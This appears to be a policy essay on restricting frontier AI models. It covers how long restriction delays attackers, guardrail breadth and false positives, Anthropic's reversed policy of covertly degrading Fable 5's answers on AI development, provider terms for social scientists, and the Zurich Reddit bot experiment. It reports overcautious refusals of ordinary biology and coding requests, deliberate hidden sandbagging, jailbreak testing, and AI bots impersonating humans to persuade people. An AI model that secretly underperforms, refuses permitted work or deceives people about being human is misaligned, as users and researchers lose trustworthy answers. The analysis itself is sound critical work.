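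AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But its testers did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter than they measured. The open models' guardrails hardly interfered with the tests. The open models also cost less to run, so price gives an attacker little reason to wait for a closed one. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

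According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so nobody can now withdraw the model. No similar comparison exists for Zero Energy, because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on it. If the usual gap holds, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra in 2027.

Attackers have begun using AI without waiting for the strongest models. In September, software companies were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined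 with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Keeping Mythos or Astra from the public did not stop the attacks. A supporter of restriction could answer that they show what criminals do once a capable model is cheap and unmonitored, and that stronger models would let criminals reach targets they can't reach now. The illegal reselling complicates both arguments, because it shows that people can get around limits on hosted access, but also that some criminals will pay for hosted models even though open ones exist.

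### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. In an invented example, a restricted model exposes 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 150 a month. If rivals catch up after three months, attackers with a comparable model will find 550 flaws still open. If rivals take five months, 250 will remain, and if they take seven, none will. The table adds two more invented rates of repair, one slower and one faster.

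| Flaws fixed each month | Open after 3 months | Open after 5 months | Open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 850 | 750 | 650 |
| 150 | 550 | 250 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle rate, a lead of seven months instead of three lets defenders fix another 550 flaws. At the slow rate they fix another 200, and at the fast rate only another 100, because they have almost finished after three months. So a longer lead helps most when defenders work fast enough to fix many flaws in the extra months, but not so fast that few flaws remain by the time those months begin.

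Real repair rates vary at least as much. Maintainers had issued 75 patches under Anthropic's programme by late May, or about 50 a month. By autumn some were working much faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Not all of those will have been serious, but the figure suggests that the slow start in spring was partly due to how the work was organised.

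The example leaves out how exposed each organisation is. Suppose each flaw affects one company in 100, independently of the others. With 550 flaws open, more than 99% of companies would still have at least one, and with 250 open, 92% would. The share falls below half only when fewer than about 70 flaws remain. A company with one open flaw is safer than a company with six, since each attack takes some work, but most companies become fully safe only when nearly all the flaws are fixed. Much of the benefit may be lost if rivals catch up a month too soon, or if a company doesn't install the patches.

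A delay can prevent harm permanently. If defenders fix a flaw in the fourth month and attackers don't get a suitable model until the fifth, an attack that depends on that flaw never happens. But if nobody fixes the flaw, restriction only delays the attack.

A provider that restricts a model to help defenders therefore has to give access to people who can fix important software, help them deal with the reports, and measure their progress. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, or defenders have stopped making progress, the argument no longer supports keeping the model from the public, which would still burden legitimate users.

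Each new model may expose flaws that earlier models missed, which makes it harder to tell when restriction should end. Suppose a new model exposes 1,000 more flaws every five months, while defenders can fix only 750 in that time. The backlog then grows by 250 with each model. This growing backlog is a reason to give defenders each new model first, and a stronger reason to help them work faster. It doesn't justify holding back an old model that attackers can already match.

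Someone who wants to restrict a model indefinitely needs a different argument. They might show that an ability will always help attackers more than defenders, or they might argue from the provider's responsibility, which doesn't depend on how long the lead lasts.

### Why biology is different

A lead of four to seven months would not give defenders in biology time to make comparable repairs. A programmer can fix a flaw once and send the patch to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people. Amodei expects such a defence to take years. AISI measured the lead only for hacking, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

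In biology, delay could still save lives even if nobody used the time to prepare. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates 100,000 expected deaths a year, and at that rate a five-month delay would prevent about 42,000. The benefit would last as long as the restriction did, so this argument can support much longer restriction than the argument from patching. But the essay says its estimate depends heavily on how many people both want to start a pandemic and have at least some of the skill to do it.

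The protection also requires every developer of such models to withhold the weights, because the risk begins once any one of them publishes. Developers can try to make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third, according to a guess in the essay. AISI reported in October 2026 that such filtering worked well in open models of proteins, but that further training might undo its effect.

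One biological defence does resemble a software patch: companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. The essay argues that much stricter checks could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help experts design new weapons. A delay would then be useful if governments used it to require those checks. The checks could start before anyone knows which virus an attacker would choose, whereas vaccine developers usually need to know the virus first.

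Marginal risk is also harder to measure in biology. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network dozens of times, but nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a model could make and release a dangerous virus. Testers have to rely on questions about virology, planning exercises and safer laboratory work. The essay notes that several models available in 2025 already did better than expert virologists on one test of practical knowledge, but guesses that even the strongest probably did not give amateurs significant help with weapons. A high score shows that a model knows a lot, but an amateur would still have to do the laboratory work.

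## How broad guardrails should be and whether users must be told

A provider that restricts a model has to decide how many harmless requests to block along with the dangerous ones, and whether to tell the people it blocks. These decisions are separate, since a guardrail can be far too broad but disclosed to users, or narrow but deceptive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guardrails of both kinds.

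### The hidden limit

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it openly passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests that looked like distillation. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but admitted that the guardrails were stricter than it would have liked. In August it explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the biology classifier.

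Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier AI development differently. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording of section 1.5 of the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wording that Anthropic has since replaced. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model read it, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or adding a small set of specially trained parameters.

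Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up developers with weaker protections, and it also argued that a technical limit would hinder people who ignored its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

### Protest and reversal

The paragraph was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who accepted the visible filters, asked in his Interconnects post why the company had not added another classifier for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

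*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. It also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. He complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when people studying Alzheimer's disease needed help with AI. His complaint probably overstates the limit, which was aimed at the development of large models, but a medical researcher training a large model could not have found out whether it applied to them.

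According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic backed down late on 10 June and said that requests for help with frontier AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

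Anthropic revised the system card the next day. In the new section 1.5, Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, but it no longer estimates the share of traffic they affect. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's guardrails broad. A classifier's developers have to draw a line somewhere between clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests. Some requests are ambiguous, such as asking for flaws in a piece of software, which either a defender or an attacker might do. Anthropic drew the line so that the guardrails cover these requests, and made the safety margin of probably harmless requests much larger than for any earlier model.

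The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are, and it gives the provider room for error when someone finds a way around the classifier. A trick that gets a request slightly past the line will usually unlock something in the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic said the bypasses people had reported by the end of June were minor ones like this.

Users mostly notice guardrails when they trigger by mistake. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, and the system switched to the weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its guardrails "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

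### How many wrong stops are worth it?

A classifier with a wide margin can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose people send a million requests in one field, and 100 of them are harmful. If the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 5% of the rest, it stops 99 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, or about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one.

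Let *B* be the average harm prevented by stopping a harmful request, and *c* the average harm done by stopping a harmless one. The classifier does more good than harm if 99 × *B* is greater than 49,995 × *c*, so *B* has to be more than 505 times *c*. If each wrong stop wastes ten minutes of someone's time, 505 of them waste about 84 hours. Stopping a harmful request then has to prevent, on average, more harm than the loss of about two weeks' full-time work.

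Most harmful requests would never lead to an attack. If one in 10,000 would, the attack has to be about five million times as bad as a wrong stop to justify the blocking. If each wrong stop wastes ten minutes of work, that is about 420 years of full-time work. A pandemic would be far worse than that, but a break-in at a small company probably would not be. A classifier with the same error rates can therefore be reasonable for guarding against biological weapons and too strict for guarding against ordinary hacking.

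The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1,000 of the million were harmful instead of 100, the classifier would stop only about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. *B* should count only marginal risk, because stopping a request prevents no harm if the fallback model or an open model would give the same help.

The ratio of 505 to one is an average, so it doesn't show how much higher the ratio is for the last few catches. The table compares the strict classifier with two less strict settings, which are also invented.

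| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly stops 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |
| Medium: catches 95%, wrongly stops 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Lenient: catches 80%, wrongly stops 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the medium setting stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 600 more harmless ones for each. Moving from medium to strict stops only four more harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Someone willing to block 505 harmless requests to stop one harmful request might still be unwilling to block 10,000, so a provider should ask what each tightening adds as well as whether the classifier is worthwhile overall.

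A classifier's mistaken blocks also do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. Fifty users who lose ten minutes each will hardly notice, but a scientist who is wrongly blocked fifty times may give up on the project.

### Why an average can mislead

Anthropic's statement that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions can be true even if biologists encounter them almost every time. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology, and that the classifiers interrupt 19 of those (95%) and 25 of the other 980. The total is then 44 interrupted sessions, or 4.4%.

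*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals scored the model twice, first accepting Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions and then counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93% to 56%, and the model's rank dropped from second to 94th.

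The guardrails also affected programmers, though unevenly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The fallbacks therefore eliminated more than two-thirds of the model's lead over Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, the guardrails made almost no difference.

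Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of all sessions in which any fallback occurred, whether or not the fallback was warranted. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK mistook it for a false-positive rate and objected that legitimate security prompts had triggered the guardrails far more often in their own tests. Both observations can be correct, because Anthropic counted sessions of every kind while the practitioner was testing security work. To find a false-positive rate, a provider has to measure the share of harmless requests it stopped. For that rate to be useful to a biologist, the provider has to measure it for biology alone.

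Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, defends launching with broad guardrails. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so the alternative to using Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using it in all of them. This is a good answer to most complaints about the launch, since even a biologist who was always switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 had the same model as the week before. It is a weaker defence of keeping the guardrails broad later, because by then the provider has had time to narrow them.

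### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic narrowed its guardrails in three steps. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the second, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the third.

| Update | Reported change | Compared with | What still went to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional biology |
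| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Earlier Fable 5 guardrails | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, most biology research |

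Cybersecurity blocks may have fallen to about 16% of their level at launch, and biology blocks to about 9%. These are only rough indications, because Anthropic measured the underlying figures in different ways and on different products.

The gains also went mostly to people with ordinary questions. Anthropic expected the August update to help students, doctors with clinical tasks, and patients reading their lab results. But five months after the launch, the public version still blocked most biology research. Patients therefore have much less reason to complain than they did at launch, while virologists without vetted access have almost as much as before.

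A classifier may block fewer requests because the rules changed, rather than because it became more accurate. Anthropic says the cybersecurity improvement in Fable 5.1 came partly from a new rule that let people use the model to find software flaws. Requests that the old rules deliberately blocked became acceptable, whether or not the classifier got better at telling attackers from defenders. This policy change may have been sensible, since less capable models could already find many flaws. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 adds that the company kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and that Fable 5.1's guardrails were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

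Outsiders can't judge any of these updates without knowing how many harmful requests the classifiers miss. In the invented example, moving from the strict setting to the medium one cuts wrong stops by 80% but lets five harmful requests through instead of one. A provider that announced only the 80% reduction would appear to have built a better classifier when it had just loosened the old one.

Anthropic published no such rate with the August update. It said it had checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The Fable 5.1 launch post gives no rate either. According to Pogorelec, the company says Fable 5.2's guardrails are as robust as before.

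Anthropic has published results from people who tried to defeat Fable 5's guardrails. At launch, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers, without finding one. One outside partner sent harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. These results are reassuring about determined attackers, but they don't measure how many harmful requests go unnoticed in ordinary use.

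No provider can measure its classifier's error rates exactly, because it doesn't know about the harmful requests it missed. But it could run each version of the classifier on the same set of harmful and harmless prompts and publish how often it missed the harmful ones and blocked the harmless ones, much as SecureBio does for whole models in biology. It could keep the prompts private so that attackers couldn't practise on them.

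### Can secrecy be justified?

The best argument for the hidden limit is that secrecy allows a narrower guardrail. Mowshowitz explains that attackers can use a visible fallback to learn which requests the classifier catches. They can then reword a request until the notice disappears, so the provider has to block a much wider range of requests. Without a notice, attackers learn less, and the provider can block fewer requests from honest users. Anthropic's warning about extra false positives after the reversal is consistent with this.

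But Mowshowitz thinks the hidden limit was a serious mistake. Even if it affected only 0.03% of requests, far more people would worry that it had affected theirs, and any odd answer about machine learning would look like sabotage. He would prefer a visible limit, even if it triggered ten times as often. On Anthropic's estimate, that would mean 3,000 visible fallbacks per million requests instead of 300 hidden ones. The people affected would at least know, and Opus 4.8 would still answer them.

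The secrecy was also less useful because Anthropic had described the limit in its system card. A well-funded rival who read the card could check for the limit by testing Fable 5 on problems with known solutions or comparing its answers with another model's. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, who are among those best able to run such tests. A graduate student is much less likely to have the time or money for them.

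The system card made the policy more honest by disclosing that some answers would be worse, and without that disclosure nobody could have objected. But users couldn't tell from this general warning which answers to distrust. Anthropic could have kept the details of its classifier private while telling users when it had been triggered, just as a bank may keep its fraud detection rules secret but still tells a customer when it has declined a payment.

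Mowshowitz notes that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, and that users rarely know when this has affected an answer. If that is acceptable, he argues, the hidden limit differs only in degree. But training changes the model for everyone, so outsiders can study the result and compare it with other models. The hidden limit changed the model only for certain requests, while the user still saw the name Fable 5 and paid the full price. It was also meant to make the answer worse while leaving it looking like the model's best effort.

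AI safety researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberately performing below one's ability. They worry that a model might do this to hide what it can do, and the Fable 5 system card has a section on testing for it. The card also lists as a danger that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic's hidden limit deliberately made Claude do something very similar. Anthropic could correctly answer that a company's decision is different from a model acting against its instructions, but a customer who gets bad code will find it hard to tell which one caused it.

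Secrecy would be easiest to defend in biology. A visible refusal may send someone designing a dangerous virus to another source, whereas a subtly useless answer might waste months of their time. Someone who judges only by consequences could accept the deception if it made a catastrophe less likely. But in the invented example, the provider would also mislead 505 honest people for each malicious one. Some of them might be working on vaccines, and they would act on the bad answers. This could spoil their experiments as well as delay them, as an open refusal would.

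Anthropic told users about its fallbacks in biology, where it feared catastrophe, but hid the limit on AI development, where it admitted it was unsure how severe the risks were. Anyone who thinks a grave enough danger can justify deception would expect the opposite.

Providers can also deal openly with people who keep probing a guardrail. Mowshowitz suggests removing them from Fable, banning their accounts, or limiting the riskiest work to approved users. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced that new API accounts could no longer edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning, which blocked a common method of distillation. The change will inconvenience a few customers, but they know about it and can adjust their software.

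### What a silently weakened answer does to research

A hidden limit can give researchers a wrong result that looks reliable. Suppose a university team tests how well a model can design training systems for other models. Without the limit, the model would succeed on 80% of the tasks. The limit affects 30% of the tasks and reduces the success rate on those to 40%. The team measures 68% and reports this as the model's ability. If the team repeats the test, it will get about 68% again and become more confident in the wrong number. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't help, because the limit will affect those too.

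Outsiders testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have measured the weakened version, and some might have become less worried about the danger that led Anthropic to impose the limit.

The hidden limit could also have misled researchers who used the model as an assistant. If Fable 5 had written poor code for an experiment, a researcher might have decided that the idea didn't work and dropped it. Weakening a model can also have effects its provider doesn't intend. Anthropic says that early prototypes of the limit made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, though the company fixed this before launch.

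A limit affecting 0.03% of traffic would have left most studies untouched, but no researcher working on AI development could have shown that their own study was unaffected. Even after the reversal, anyone who used Fable 5 for such work in its first days cannot tell from reading the answers which ones were affected.

With an open fallback, a researcher can report the two models' answers separately, so readers know which results from the stronger model are missing. However, the blocked tasks may be harder than the rest, and nobody can tell how the stronger model would have done on them.

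Researchers also need the notice in a form they can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had written it. A team that saved only the answers would have mixed the two models' work without knowing it, even though Anthropic had technically disclosed every switch. For research, each saved answer should include the name of the model that wrote it and the reason for any switch.

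## What providers' terms of use allow social scientists to do

A provider's terms of use can forbid a study even if no guardrail blocks any of its requests. A sociologist might ask a model whether each of 5,000 posts sounds angry, get an answer for every post, and still be breaking the contract they accepted when they opened the account.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They first put each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, into a table, then checked which other companies had similar clauses and added any that Anthropic lacked. Their summary lists rules for Anthropic in all 15 broad categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. The summary misses some rules. For example, it lists none for Google on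 privacy, although Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars violating people's privacy and tracking them without consent.

The team concluded that the terms leave researchers unsure what they may do, because some clauses are vague and one company may forbid what another allows. Every company except Google has revised its terms since then, so some of the team's examples need checking against the current wording.

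### Emotions and personality

Many social scientists use sentiment analysis, sorting texts by the feelings they express. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars techniques used to "infer emotions of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons", and Davidson and colleagues think this could hinder such research. The current policy keeps the ban, but the same section allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. This probably covers a study of whether a million anonymised posts became gloomier after an election, but not one that estimates how lonely each of 200 named students feels, unless it has a medical purpose. The exception is also somewhat circular, because anonymising the posts doesn't help if inferring emotions is itself the prohibited purpose.

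OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have a narrower rule. They prohibit inferring an individual's emotions only in workplaces and education, again with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A political scientist may therefore measure anger in posts about a tax, but an education researcher may not measure boredom in pupils' messages.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's on personality research. They forbid customers to use its services to classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Personality psychologists do this routinely. Davidson and colleagues, for example, cite a study that predicted people's personalities from how they used their smartphones. Participants' consent might not make such a study acceptable, because OpenAI mentions consent in its rule on facial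 recognition databases but not in this one. Anthropic's nearest rule prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", so a psychologist with signed consent forms could probably use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to score volunteers' sociability.

Read literally, OpenAI's rule covers even a political scientist who places members of parliament on a left-right scale based on their speeches. Few people would call that an invasion of privacy, and OpenAI may have been thinking of companies that secretly rate their customers.

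### Extremism and security research

OpenAI also bars predicting whether an individual will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues think this rules out using its models to look for online signals of violence or terrorism. That reading seems too broad, because a study that compares what violent and peaceful groups posted doesn't predict any individual's crimes. A study that gave every user a risk score, though, would come close to violating the ban.

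Anthropic's rule on tracking may be a bigger obstacle. It prohibits monitoring a person's online activities or associations without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. Extremism researchers can rarely ask their subjects for consent, so they would have to rely on the exception for anonymised analysis.

In November 2025, OpenAI required its own approval for national security and intelligence uses. Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to apply, and feared that projects with military funding could not use OpenAI's models at all. But the rule is about the purpose of the work, so it should not cover a study of loneliness among veterans just because a defence ministry funds it. The new policy extends the approval requirement to law enforcement, which could affect a criminologist who evaluates AI in police interviews, one of the uses that Davidson and colleagues want independent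 researchers to examine.

### Persuasion and impersonation

Psychologists sometimes mislead participants and tell them the truth afterwards. Davidson and colleagues worry about an Anthropic clause against manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour "by impairing decision-making". However, the clause applies to a "product or service", and a laboratory experiment is not clearly either. Giving volunteers good arguments also doesn't impair their decision-making.

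The rules on impersonation are harder to get around. Anthropic forbids fake personas meant to convince people that they are dealing with a human. An earlier version of its policy, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, also barred this, and the current version adds examples such as "bots that claim to be human". A researcher who tells volunteers that their partner is a person breaks the rule, even if they reveal the truth an hour later, but one who asks volunteers to guess whether their partner is a machine arguably does not.

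DeepSeek (2026) seems to focus mainly on the impersonation of real people, but it also requires anyone who publishes a model's output to label it as AI-generated. Google bars impersonation only when someone does it "in order to deceive", which still describes many psychology experiments. xAI's policy, which now appears under the name SpaceXSI, prohibits fake accounts and requires openness about using AI (SpaceXSI, 2026).

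OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid users to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. They also forbid personalised messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one. A researcher testing whether AI-written advertisements change votes has to make some advertisements. Showing them to a few hundred paid volunteers might not count as campaigning, but OpenAI doesn't discuss experiments. Anthropic also had a broad ban, but narrowed it after users complained that it limited policy research, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), so researchers can get rules changed by complaining.

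### Using a model's labels to train another

Researchers often save money by having a large model label a few thousand documents, then using the labels to train a small classifier that can sort millions more. Anthropic prohibits using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without its authorisation, whether or not the new model competes with Claude. OpenAI's ban also covers labels, but only when they are used to train models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. A classifier that saves a researcher from paying OpenAI to label the other documents might count as a substitute, though OpenAI was presumably more worried about rival chatbots. DeepSeek expressly permits customers to train other models.

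### Exceptions for researchers

Davidson and colleagues overlooked exceptions in Google's and DeepSeek's terms. Google can waive its rules on scientific or educational grounds, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* specifically mentions academic uses. DeepSeek lists academic research among its permitted uses. Researchers can't be very certain of either exception, because Google says only that it "may" make one and DeepSeek's other rules still apply.

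| Provider | Date of current terms | Provision for research the terms might forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, but none for social science |
| DeepSeek | 27 March 2026 | Academic research is a permitted use if it follows the other rules |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Possible exceptions on scientific or educational grounds |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
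| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | 14 August 2026 | No general exception for research |

The date for Anthropic comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic says it may adapt its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, so some agencies can negotiate rules that a sociologist has to accept.

Davidson and colleagues don't name any researcher whom a provider has punished for breaking these terms. They also didn't interview researchers, and acknowledge that interviews would help confirm their conclusions. Their paper is good evidence of what the terms could forbid, but not of how often researchers change or abandon a study because of them. Ignoring the terms is still risky, because Anthropic can limit or suspend an account if it merely suspects a violation, which could interrupt a project.

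### The Zurich experiment

Providers also have reason to be wary of a general exemption for research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

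The team reported in a draft paper that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models that the Reddit users had given informed consent.

The researchers defended themselves in a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that people in this forum ask for opposing arguments. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

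A faculty ethics committee had reviewed a project of four studies, including this one, and advised the researchers to inform participants and obey the platform's rules (Ho, 2025). The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university refused to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish.

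Many people objected to the deception. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop debating on the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which she wrote with two colleagues, condemns the Zurich study but defends experiments that researchers conduct openly. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first.

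The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that a committee may waive consent if the study carries only the risks of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the waiver. Researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would require researchers studying a community to get permission from whoever is responsible for it, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying a school.

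The Zurich study met few of these conditions. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, and the researchers did not ask the moderators. It is less clear whether another method would have worked. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its members. That method can't show whether people in a live discussion notice that they are talking to a machine, and the Zurich team reported that none of the users had raised this concern.

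Anthropic's current terms would prohibit such an experiment because they ban fake personas, bots that claim to be human, and getting around other platforms' rules. But the Zurich team knowingly broke the forum's rule, so a provider's terms might not have stopped them either. Most of the research that worries Davidson and colleagues is also very different from the Zurich experiment. Measuring the mood of anonymised posts, for example, doesn't involve deceiving anyone.

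### A "research use" addendum

Davidson and colleagues want policymakers and universities to press providers for a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including research on sensitive subjects, "with appropriate ethical oversight". It could follow the licences that universities already sign for commercial software and datasets. A psychologist could then use any provider's model to score consenting volunteers' personalities, and a team studying extremism would know in advance which analyses were allowed. The addendum would not change the guardrails, so a model might still refuse to analyse some texts. Testing the guardrails would need a separate safe harbour.

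The proposal does not specify who would certify that a study is genuine. If providers did, they would be choosing who may study their own products, as they do with vetted access. University ethics committees are more independent and already review research on people. But the Zurich committee's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following it. Even a binding decision would cover only the study's plan, and a model can write things its users did not plan. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

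An addendum that required ethics approval for every study would also make simple text analysis harder than it is now. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined mentioned ethics review or a similar term. Some of the other teams may have had approval without mentioning it, but many people who analyse public posts probably never ask a committee.

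It would make more sense to match the oversight to what a study does to people. Researchers who analyse existing texts and report only on groups could use the addendum without a certificate. For experiments on volunteers who have consented, a letter from an ethics committee should normally be enough. Experiments on people who don't know they are taking part need a binding decision, the community's permission, a plan to inform participants afterwards, and checks on what the model writes while the study is running. The Zurich committee has moved in this direction. Swissinfo reported that the committee plans a stricter review process and will coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms.

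Researchers without a university would need somewhere else to apply, such as a national research council or a university that agreed to review their projects for a fee.

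## How guardrails change the results of social science

Even when a provider's terms allow a study, its guardrails can change the results. A model may refuse to process some of the material, which leaves gaps in the data. It may also answer every question but tend towards mild or cautious answers, perhaps because of its safety training. Researchers can count refusals, but this tendency is harder to detect, and harder to attribute to guardrails, because models also make mistakes for many other reasons.

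### Models as research instruments

Social scientists often use models to label data. A researcher might give a model a definition of hate speech and have it sort 100,000 posts that student assistants would once have read. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested models on labelling or gave advice about it. Eighty-five recommended using models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those ignored the need to validate the labels.

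Researchers also use models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person, such as a retired miner who distrusts the government, and ask the model to answer as that person would. This lets them test a questionnaire cheaply before paying people to answer it. Others use models to write material for experiments, such as ten versions of a political post that differ only in how angry they sound.

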